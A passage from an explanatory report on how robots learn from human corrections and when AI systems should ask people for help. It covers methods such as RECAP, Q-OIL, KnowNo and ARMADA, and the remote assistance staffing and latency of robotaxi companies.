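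Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with two established reinforcement learning methods. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the data but gives more weight to better actions, and proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy in small, limited steps. Neither came close to RECAP's throughput. Advantage-weighted regression produced a policy that succeeded reasonably often but was much slower.

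Physical Intelligence also ran longer demonstrations. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, although the company says the run lasted from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. In a home it had not seen before, the robot folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption, and in a factory it assembled boxes for real packaging. The company puts the totals at 50 items of laundry and 59 boxes for chocolates. It hasn't published how many such runs it attempted, so the demonstrations show that the robot can work for this long, but not how often it would.

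All these results come from the developer, whose researchers measured the gains in the same setting where they had collected the extra data. The figures therefore show how much practice helps a robot at a familiar workstation. The main evidence for performance somewhere new is the demonstration in the unfamiliar home, and the company has published no success rate for it.

### How much came from the corrections?

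Neither version of the paper shows how much of the robot's improvement came from corrections and how much from autonomous practice. People corrected the robot in 51% of the espresso attempts, 39% of the varied laundry attempts and 37.5% of the box attempts. These percentages don't measure how much the corrections helped, because a few good corrections could matter more or less than hundreds of ordinary attempts.

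The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that practice helps, because the robot's throughput rose by 50% in rounds without any corrections. Amin and colleagues say one practical reason for leaving corrections out was that it became hard for a person to step in and improve on the policy as it approached the speed of the expert who had demonstrated the task.

For the conference version, Amin and colleagues also trained a policy without the autonomous attempts, and it did worse than the full method. But they ran this comparison on T-shirts and shorts, the task that needed corrections least. They report that the relative usefulness of corrections and autonomous attempts varied by task and that combining them generally worked best, but they don't give figures for each task. They would have to train an espresso policy without corrections and compare it with the full version to isolate how much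 corrections contributed.

In a further experiment, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and they counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the 2025 version attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but not that it did so without human help.

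Even when people gave no corrections, they did much of the work. They had to mark each attempt, including 843 for espresso alone, as a success or a failure, and put the shirt, cup or cardboard back for the next one.

### Do people correct robots well?

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in and how well they act when they do. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a strong policy and a value function as benchmarks.

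In this study, people usually took over after the robot had been stuck for a while or had undone some of its progress. The robot's individual moves scored almost the same just before a takeover as at other times. Many earlier simulations had assumed that people take over when the robot makes a bad move.

A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the interventions in data set aside for testing, while a rule based on bad individual moves identified 45%. Both rules raised many false alarms. Only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the progress rule were correct, compared with 11% for the other rule. Stalled progress therefore better explains when people step in, but much of their timing remains unexplained.

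The corrections did not always improve on the robot's own choice. The person's action scored higher in 51.8–69.9% of corrections. On average, reaching the goal after a human action during a takeover would take 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as long after an action from an ordinary demonstration. About 30% of the intervention segments moved the robot further from its goal.

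People are better at demonstrating a task than at taking over from a robot in trouble, plausibly because they start a demonstration from a position they have prepared for. In a takeover, they start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached and have to work out what to do while already in control.

These numbers may understate people's skill. The study scored participants with a learned model, which can give a low score to a sound approach that differs from its own, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. The participants also used a desktop controller that allowed only four kinds of movement, and professional operators with better controls might do much better. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that every correction deserves a positive label. If operators at a customer's site performed like these eight people, RECAP would train the policy to imitate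 many actions that were no better than its own.

Researchers often use simulated supervisors to save time when comparing learning methods, so the findings also affect these comparisons. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods with four human supervisors and then with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the people, while the one that reacted to bad individual moves favoured HG-DAgger more than the human results justified. The test was small, but it suggests that some published comparisons may depend on an unrealistic supervisor.

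### Treating a correction as a suggestion

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, also called Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to look for a solution. The robot gets a small bonus for the actions a person took during an intervention. This makes the policy more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward then determines whether it keeps them.

This kind of bonus can backfire. In reinforcement learning, a model called a critic estimates the long-term reward of each action, partly from the value of the situation the action leads to. If people rescue the robot whenever it gets stuck, and each rescue earns a bonus, the critic may assign a high value to getting stuck.

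Suppose a clumsy grasp leads to a situation worth 0.3 and a clean grasp leads to one worth 0.4, but the clumsy grasp also prompts a human rescue that carries a bonus of 0.2. A single critic that counts the bonus would value the situation after the clumsy grasp at about 0.5, so the policy would learn to prefer the clumsy grasp.

Q-OIL avoids this by using two critics. The task critic counts only the real reward for completing the task. The optimistic critic adds the bonus to the human's corrective action, but uses the task critic to estimate the value of everything after it. In the example, the optimistic critic gives the rescue a high value, but the grasp that made it necessary still has a value of only 0.3. The policy learns from the optimistic critic. As the robot improves and people intervene less, the bonus has less influence because fewer actions carry it.

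In simulation, the version with two critics worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic performed worse as the bonus grew.

In a test of Q-OIL with people, four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all, and Q-OIL reached the highest success rates with fewer interventions. A single supervisor also used Q-OIL to train a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than that of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

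The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a VLA on two tasks for a pair of robot arms. They compared it with a simpler method that combines copying and reinforcement learning without the bonus. The first task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 test attempts, while the simpler method never succeeded. The second was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the simpler method in three. People controlled the robot for a smaller share of the training steps with Q-OIL than with the simpler method, at 18.1% compared with 25.2% on the backpack task and 10.7% compared with 23.8% on the pouring task. The pouring test is too small to estimate the difference reliably, but the backpack result is harder to attribute to chance.

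Q-OIL's developers also ran their own tests, although they work at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, not at a company that sells this robot. They did not compare Q-OIL with RECAP, so the results don't show which is better. When they varied the quality of the simulated supervisor, they found that plain copying through HG-DAgger was competitive if corrections were perfect, and that Q-OIL's lead was largest if corrections were poor. The better method for a workplace may therefore depend on how skilled its operators are and how well they can control the robot.

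### Humanoid robots are harder to take over

To take over a humanoid robot with jointed fingers, an operator has to control its whole body. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers from the Chinese company XPENG Robotics and three universities do this with motion capture. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses. An operator in a virtual-reality headset copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor then hands over control.

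Even skilled operators started badly when they took control. They pulled the robot's hands back, hesitated or needed time to get used to its position. They couldn't feel what the hands were touching, and their movements didn't translate perfectly into the robot's. The researchers therefore divide each attempt with an intervention into three parts: the policy's run, an adaptation period in which the operator adjusts to the robot, and the recovery in which the operator finishes the job.

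ROVE applies a penalty of 500 points at the end of the adaptation period, as if the attempt had failed. The value function then learns to assign a low value to the robot's actions leading up to the correction and to the operator's fumbling, but it evaluates the recovery separately. RECAP, by contrast, would label the fumbling as good along with the rest of the correction.

The second change in ROVE is to give better results more weight in the value function. Suppose half the attempts from a certain position score −100 and the other half score −500. The ordinary average, −300, is a poor guide to what a competent robot could achieve from there. If results above the estimate count nine times as much as results below it, the estimate settles at −140. This estimate is optimistic, but it is based on recoveries that somebody has actually made.

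The value function also learns from videos of people doing the same tasks with their own hands. These videos show what progress and recovery look like, though not how the robot should move its joints. Without them, the value function gave too high a score to a whiteboard that the robot had only partly wiped.

The researchers tested ROVE on two tasks with an XPENG humanoid. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its policy often hesitated, apparently because it had copied the operators' hesitation. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than RECAP. Since XPENG researchers chose the tasks, ran RECAP and designed ROVE for this kind of robot, the comparison needs independent confirmation. Teegavarapu and colleagues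 tested HG-DAgger and Q-OIL with human supervisors on a simulated arm, and HG-DAgger again did worse. They too attributed this to HG-DAgger copying imperfect corrections.

### Nudging the robot without taking over

A person can correct a robot while it keeps control, which avoids a clumsy takeover. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that many failures are near misses, such as a gripper that stops slightly to one side of a cup. Correcting such a mistake doesn't require full teleoperation.

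With FlowCorrect, a system developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a person corrects the robot by holding down a button on a virtual-reality controller and moving the controller slightly in the direction the robot should go. The system adds this small offset to the robot's planned movement. When the person releases the button, the offset fades and the robot returns to its own plan. The robot plans about once a second but responds to nudges about 15 times a second, so the person sees the effect almost at once.

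The original policy stays unchanged, and a small add-on with about 10,000 adjustable parameters learns the nudges. The policy plans each movement by starting from random numbers and shifting them in several steps until they form a path for the gripper. The add-on adjusts those shifts so that the path ends where the person wanted. If the policy would have moved the gripper 10 centimetres and the person nudged it to 12, the add-on learns to steer the later steps towards 12.

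A correction for one cup should not change how the robot handles everything else. Welte and colleagues therefore include a gate that controls how strongly the add-on steers the policy, and also train the add-on on a few successful attempts that needed no correction. They tested the system on a real robot that picked up and placed objects, poured, set cups upright and inserted parts. After a few corrections, the robot succeeded in 80% of the cases where it had failed, and it performed as well as before in the cases it could already handle.

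Nudging a robot takes less effort than taking over its controls, but it suits fewer problems because a small adjustment works only when the robot's existing plan is nearly right. A nudge can move a gripper to the handle of a cup, but it can't easily show a robot how to separate two sheets of cardboard or refold a crumpled shirt.

### Learning from many robots at once

Physical Intelligence collected its practice data for RECAP on four robots for the T-shirts and three for the boxes. A company with robots at many sites could pool their corrections and attempts, which matters most for rare problems. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a robot that makes 20 attempts a day will encounter it about once every 50 days, while a hundred such robots will encounter it about twice a day in total.

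RECAP suits this kind of pooling because it grades each action by its result, regardless of which version of the policy produced it, so data from robots with older software remains useful. Physical Intelligence thinks autonomous experience could become the largest source of training data as more robots go to work, while demonstrations would teach new skills and corrections would refine them.

When corrections are pooled, a poor one, such as a hesitant takeover, can also affect every robot that receives the update rather than just one. Corrections that reflect local context can be right in one place and wrong in another. For example, households fold towels differently. Unless the shared policy has information about which household it is in, it will learn a mixture of their habits, and the owners will have to keep correcting it.

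## When should a system ask a person for help?

Most of the learning methods described so far need a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in, which ties up one person per robot. If the system can ask for help, the same person can look after several robots or do other work between requests, but the system then needs a rule for when to ask.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

Suppose a system is about to act and has a probability p of being wrong. If a mistake costs L, acting alone costs pL on average. Asking costs c, which covers the person's time and the delay. The person also gives a wrong answer with probability q, so asking costs c + qL on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

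p > c/L + q

Suppose a packing robot has to choose between two cartons, one of which contains glass. A wrong choice costs $500, a question costs $1, and the person answers wrongly 1% of the time. The robot should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above 1/500 + 0.01, or 1.2%. Most of that threshold comes from human error, so halving the cost of a question would lower it only to 1.1%, while halving the person's error rate would lower it to 0.7%. The cost of the question matters more when less is at stake. If the worst outcome is a badly folded towel that costs $5 to fix, the robot should ask only when its chance of a mistake is above 21%.

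The rule assumes that a person's mistake does as much harm as the system's, and that the person is equally reliable on every question. But a case that is hard for the system may also be hard for the person, who may answer wrongly. A remote worker did so when a robotaxi asked about a school bus. The rule also assumes that every question disrupts the person equally, but the tenth in an hour is probably more disruptive than the first.

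The most demanding assumption is that the system's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose the packing robot's true chance of a mistake is 5%, but it estimates 0.5%. It goes ahead at an average cost of $25, when asking would have cost $6. If the true chance is 0.5% and it estimates 5%, it asks at a cost of $6, when acting would have cost $2.50 on average. In this example, overconfidence adds $19 to the average cost, over five times the $3.50 that underconfidence adds.

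### Estimating the chance of a mistake

The way to estimate whether a system needs help that takes the least computation is to use the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word or answer it might produce, and many vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate movements in a similar way. These probabilities can be badly wrong. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If every movement the robot is considering leads to the right-hand hole, a model that checks the robot's plans tends to approve one with high confidence, without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed.

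Engineers can also run several models, or one model several times, and measure how much the predictions differ. This takes more computing, and a large difference does not always mean danger. A robot can pick up a cup in many good ways, so ten predictions can all differ and all succeed. The predictions can also all be wrong in the same way. A variant that takes less computing compares each newly planned stretch of movement with the plan the robot made a moment earlier. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this comparison with a measure of how unusual the model's internal state is, and needs no examples of failure.

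The third approach is to train a separate failure detector. *SAFE* (2025) found that a VLA's internal features carry information about success and failure that is similar across tasks. Its detector is trained on successful and failed attempts, and uses those features to estimate the likelihood of failure as a single score. It can be applied to tasks outside its training data.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained small detectors on the pattern of a vision-language-action model's uncertainty as it generated each robot movement. The paper compared two kinds of training label. For one detector, an expert marked every step at which the robot needed help. For the other, the researchers recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, which is much less work. In failed attempts, the detector trained on step-by-step labels first asked for help at about the sixth step on average,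 and the other at about the eighth. But the detector trained on step-by-step labels also interrupted successful attempts almost six times as often.

Detecting a failure is easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports detectors that, on a real robot, identified the type of failure correctly more than half the time in cases like those they were trained on. In unfamiliar cases they were right 13–22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A remote operator should therefore not rely on such a system's diagnosis in a new place.

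### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

A score of 0.8 from any of these methods does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of success. Engineers have to calibrate the score by comparing it with what happened in past cases. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for doing this, uses past cases with known answers to determine which options a system must keep to include the right one at a chosen rate.

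*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the language model lists up to four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each.

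To calibrate KnowNo, the researchers collected 400 example cases and labelled the correct option in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. Each case's score was one minus the probability the model gave the correct option, so a higher score meant a worse prediction. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st lowest of the 400 scores. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1.

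Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options less than 0.1 each. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.93, only one option would have remained and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old ones. The cut-off will therefore exclude the correct option in at most about 15% of new cases. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular 400 cases they had drawn. For jobs with several steps, they ranked each whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step.

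This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, 87% of plans were still correct, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%. Robots that meet their success target may still need a lot of attention. In a test with a robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, KnowNo completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

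### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movement that follows. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person always answers correctly (q = 0 in the asking rule).

The success rate is also an average over all cases, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time could be right about nearly every cup and wrong about most of the medicines. Conformal prediction treats all mistakes as equally serious unless engineers build in the differences, for example by setting a stricter target for medicines. The asking rule includes the seriousness of a mistake through L, but it needs a trustworthy value of p. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes both kinds of policy for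 a robot that has to identify an object, one that weighs finishing the task against the burden of asking and one that uses a conformal threshold.

Most importantly for a robot that moves between workplaces, the new cases must come from the same source as the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in one office kitchen may meet different bowls, different lighting and people who phrase their requests differently in the next. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for how much the guarantee weakens. If the allowed error rate is ε, the number of calibration cases is N, and d measures the difference between the old and new cases from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the guaranteed limit on errors rises to

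ε + N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

With 400 calibration cases, a 15% limit and a difference d of only 0.1, the limit rises to about 34%. This is a worst case, and the robot may do much better. But the robot's owner usually doesn't know d, and nobody can rely on the original 85% without collecting cases in the new kitchen.

Karli and colleagues calibrated conformal thresholds on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, then moved the objects and added new ones. The thresholds still caught most of the steps that needed help, but they raised so many false alarms that their overall accuracy was close to chance. The trained detectors also got worse, but generally by less. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by including deliberately altered scenes in both training and calibration.

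### Newer methods: what to ask for and how often

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any plan a person chooses. Yuan and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the robot act, ask a question or request a takeover. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and the system uses conformal prediction to select which to keep. If several different results remain, the robot asks the person what they want. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a takeover so that someone can show it the movement.

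To reduce overconfidence, the vision-language model first lists what the person might have meant, including that they might be left-handed, and then rates the movements for each possibility. Asking the model to reason step by step without this structure worked badly, because some versions asked for clarification almost every time.

The researchers measured human effort on two real tasks as the share of steps at which a person intervened. On placing a cup in a bin, it was 6% with their method, 10% when a person decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several models triggered the request. On inserting a table leg, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The method's advantage over letting a person decide is small on the second task. It also depends on counting each question as one step of intervention, however long the person takes to answer.

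Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking for help by whether the robot completes the whole job. Their detector estimates how far the robot's planned movement is from what an expert would do. They run a set of practice tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures. Suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate. A robot whose true failure rate was 20% would fail ten or fewer of 100 tasks only about 0.6% of the time, so such a result is strong evidence that the threshold keeps failures below the limit. The method applies a stricter standard when there are many candidates, because one of them could pass by luck. It then picks the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help.

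In simulation, the method met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set. The targets were modest, between 35% and 80%, and the robot asked for help at 14–66% of its decision points. With one of the three models, asking at about half of all decision points raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it to only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments. The expert that answered was another trained policy, which doesn't get tired or annoyed, so the study provides little evidence of how people would cope with this many requests.

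Liu and colleagues also stored the expert's corrections for the robot to consult later. The robot then succeeded more often and asked for help less often, but each added correction changed its behaviour and made the old threshold unreliable, so they had to run new practice tasks after every update. A company that updates its robots every week would have to do the same, or its stated success rate would describe an earlier version.

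### ARMADA: one operator for several robots

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for several robots in which a failure detector replaces the person who watches each one. The detector, FLOAT, turns the camera images from the attempt so far into lists of numbers and compares the whole sequence with every human demonstration of the task. Its score measures how much the attempt differs from the closest demonstration. If the score exceeds a threshold based on earlier successful attempts, the robot puts a request in a queue and an idle operator takes over.

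By then, the job may be impossible to finish. Once a robot has knocked over a cup of marbles, even a skilled operator can't make it pour them into a bowl. ARMADA therefore rewinds the robot to the last point where the mismatch score was at most a fifth of its current value. A person puts the marbles back in the cup, and the operator shows the robot what it should have done.

The researchers tested ARMADA on pouring marbles, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They began with 50 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds of attempts, retraining the policy after the first and second. Over the three rounds, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method that learns from both human and robot actions. ARMADA's success rate also rose more than four times as much as Sirius's.

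ARMADA's intervention rate had more room to fall because it started higher, as rewinding requires extra human work. But Sirius needs somebody to watch the robot the whole time, and the intervention rate leaves out that labour. Much of the policy's improvement also came from rewinding. In tests without it, the gains from retraining were noticeably smaller.

Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's accuracy averaged nearly 95%, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failed attempts it flags and the share of successful attempts it doesn't flag. Their detailed results give 94.5% for the marble task but only 80.2% for the mug task. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to just 93.7%, so the reported average probably comes from a different set of runs. On the mug task, FLOAT missed about 22% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful attempts.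 It can flag a slow grasp as a failure, and it tends to detect subtle early mistakes late because it reacts to what has already happened.

### Learning to defer in work with people

A robot can often ask a narrow question, such as which bowl to use. In clinics and social services, a system more often hands over the whole case, which is called escalation. Some escalation follows a fixed rule. For example, a service may require its system to pass every message that mentions suicide to a professional, however confident the model is, because a mistake could be fatal.

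For other cases, developers can train the system to decide who should handle each one. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel called this "learning to defer" in a 2018 paper. For each case, the system estimates its own chance of error and the professional's, so q in the asking rule varies.

Suppose a clinic's system sorts incoming referral letters by urgency. For one letter, the system has an 8% chance of error and the clinician 2%. For a second letter, which leaves out the main symptoms, the system has a 20% chance of error and the clinician 25%. A rule based only on the system's confidence would send the clinician the second letter before the first. A system trained by learning to defer would prioritize the first letter, because the clinician is less likely than the system to get it wrong. The second letter needs a phone call to the patient or the referring doctor, but neither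 method would lead to one unless developers add it as an option.

To learn when to ask for help, the system needs records of what professionals decided in similar cases and of what the right decision was. Social work often lacks the second kind of record. If a social worker closes a case and the family never contacts the service again, nobody may find out whether closing it was right. A system trained only on the professionals' decisions would learn to predict their habits, including their mistakes. It would also need new data when staff change, because experienced and new social workers make different errors.

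Deferral also has to fit the time reviewers have. If 60 cases exceed the threshold and the team can examine only 20, the service needs to rank them by how much a professional is likely to improve the result and how serious a mistake would be. Otherwise the team may spend its day on the cases that arrived first.

### Too few requests and too many

A system that is confident in a wrong answer doesn't ask for help, so a person who only answers requests will never see the error. Lowering the threshold for asking doesn't help much if the system is almost certain of the wrong answer. Reviewing a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone can find such errors, but only slowly if they are rare. If a system handles 10,000 cases alone and makes 50 confident errors, a 2% sample contains 200 cases and, on average, one of the errors.

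A system can also waste people's time by asking for help too often, even if its detector seems accurate. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 10 of 1,000 cases, and its detector flags nine of them but also 5% of the correct cases. Staff receive about 59 requests, and about 50 of them (85%) are unnecessary. Karli and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem with their robot arm, even before they changed the scene. One conformal threshold caught 82% of the steps that needed help, but only 32% of its requests were justified. Their detector with step-by-step labels caught 78% of those steps, and 80% of its requests were justified.

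People who receive mostly needless requests may start to approve them without reading, especially if each comes with a suggested answer, which automation bias makes them more likely to accept. This raises q, the person's error rate in the asking rule. If carelessness raises the error rate of the person who answers the packing robot from 1% to 10%, the threshold for asking rises from 1.2% to 10.2%, and many of the robot's questions are no longer worth asking. The careless approvals are also recorded as decisions that a person checked.

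Raising the threshold for asking for help reduces requests but allows more mistakes. Better detection of when the system needs help can reduce both. A clinic's system can also make its requests less disruptive by collecting routine questions for one daily review and interrupting staff only for urgent ones.

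## How do remote operators support deployed vehicles and robots?

A robotaxi or warehouse robot that needs help may send a request to a person thousands of miles away. Most robotaxi companies let that person only send guidance to the vehicle, while Weave's remote staff take control of its laundry robot's arms. In both cases, the number of remote staff a company needs depends on how much attention each machine requires.

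### One request, from question to action

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how the Alphabet-owned robotaxi company handles its cars' requests for remote help. Suppose a car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot confidently determine which lane they close. The car sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who can watch live video from the exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent replies that the cones close the left lane. The car uses this answer along with its sensor data to plan a route, then drives it.

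The car stays in control while it waits. Traffic may clear or the software may work out the answer, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. For instance, Waymo's cars don't normally enter private driveways, but an agent can suggest using one to make way for a truck on a narrow street. If the car still can't continue, roadside staff drive it away.

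Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, also limits its remote staff to giving advice. They have no way to steer, brake or accelerate a truck. If nobody answers a request, the truck should reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora was replying to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who questioned seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff in February 2026.

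Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that an agent's advice reaches the car within seconds on average. The system sends each request to a free agent certified for that type of task, who then returns to a common pool. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Agents don't watch particular cars between requests, so they will not notice a problem unless a car reports it.

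More serious events go to Waymo's Event Response Team, senior agents in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer moved a Waymo car during the response to a shooting in Austin, Texas. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes.

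Remote agents cannot help with an emergency that unfolds in a second or two. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked by itself. An agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

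### Remote driving and the cost of delay

Of the seven companies Markey questioned, only Tesla said its remote staff can drive a vehicle. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Operators can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination, restart its systems and talk to the passengers.

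Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the results of the investigation, including each company's latency, which is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator.

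| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, but can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Median of 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
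| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

These delays would be dangerous for remote driving at normal speeds. A car at 35 mph travels almost 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. With that delay in each direction, the car would travel almost 4 metres before the remote driver saw the video and almost 4 more before it received the driver's command, plus the distance it covered while the driver reacted. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel about 1.1 metres during each delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

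Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's office argues that the distance makes delays and disruptions more likely. Waymo replies that the network route matters more than physical distance, and points out that its centres in Arizona and Michigan have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. But by its own figures, messages from the Philippines take two-thirds longer than those from the American centres.

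For advice, that difference is small compared with the time a person needs to think. If an agent takes five seconds to study the scene and answer, sending the request to the Philippines instead of Michigan adds only about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. The scene can change while the agent is thinking, but the car keeps monitoring the road and can often respond safely. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

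Markey's office also objects that the Philippine agents hold local driving licences, not American ones. Waymo says they learn the road rules of the places they serve and must pass tests for each type of request before answering it. Waymo hasn't published a comparison of error rates between Philippine and American agents, which would help show whether this preparation is an adequate substitute for an American licence.

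### How many cars can one agent support?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

Many of those vehicles are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles every hour, or an average of 8 mph per vehicle. If a car averages 16 mph while it is on the road, about half the fleet is on the road at a time, and each agent covers about 21 moving cars.

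Staffing also limits how often agents can answer requests. Seventy agents working at once have about 10.6 seconds for every mile the fleet drives. If a typical answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, they can give at most one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives, or one for every 5.7 miles if it takes a minute.

The actual rate must be lower, because no team is busy every second and some agents spend much longer on collisions or calls with police. It could be far lower. If the cars needed one 30-second answer every 20 miles, only about ten of the 70 agents would be busy on average, though Waymo might still want the other 60 for rush hour and emergencies. The figures also don't limit the number of requests that the cars resolve before an agent spends any time on them, so staffing alone can't show how often the cars request help.

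### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and in what share of cases a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None of the seven gave either number. Waymo said the figures were trade secrets that competitors could use to judge its engineering progress. It said requests per mile had fallen over time but did not say by how much.

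Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars sometimes send one even when they could confidently proceed, and they usually resolve the situation before an agent responds. That is a fair criticism of a simple count, which a company could lower just by raising the threshold for sending requests. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the car's plan, and the criticism doesn't apply to that figure.

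May Mobility objected in its letter that the companies have no standard way of counting, so their figures could mislead. Markey's office considers the numbers essential for judging how autonomous the vehicles are. A regulator could address May Mobility's objection by defining what to count. The most useful measures for safety would be the number of answers people give per thousand miles, the share of answers that change the vehicle's plan, and the share that later prove wrong.

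Motional came closest to disclosing a trend. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, which it credits to its vehicles' improved ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. These percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. If the number of interactions for other reasons stayed constant, the total fell by almost 90%. If the total stayed constant, interactions for other reasons increased more than ninefold.

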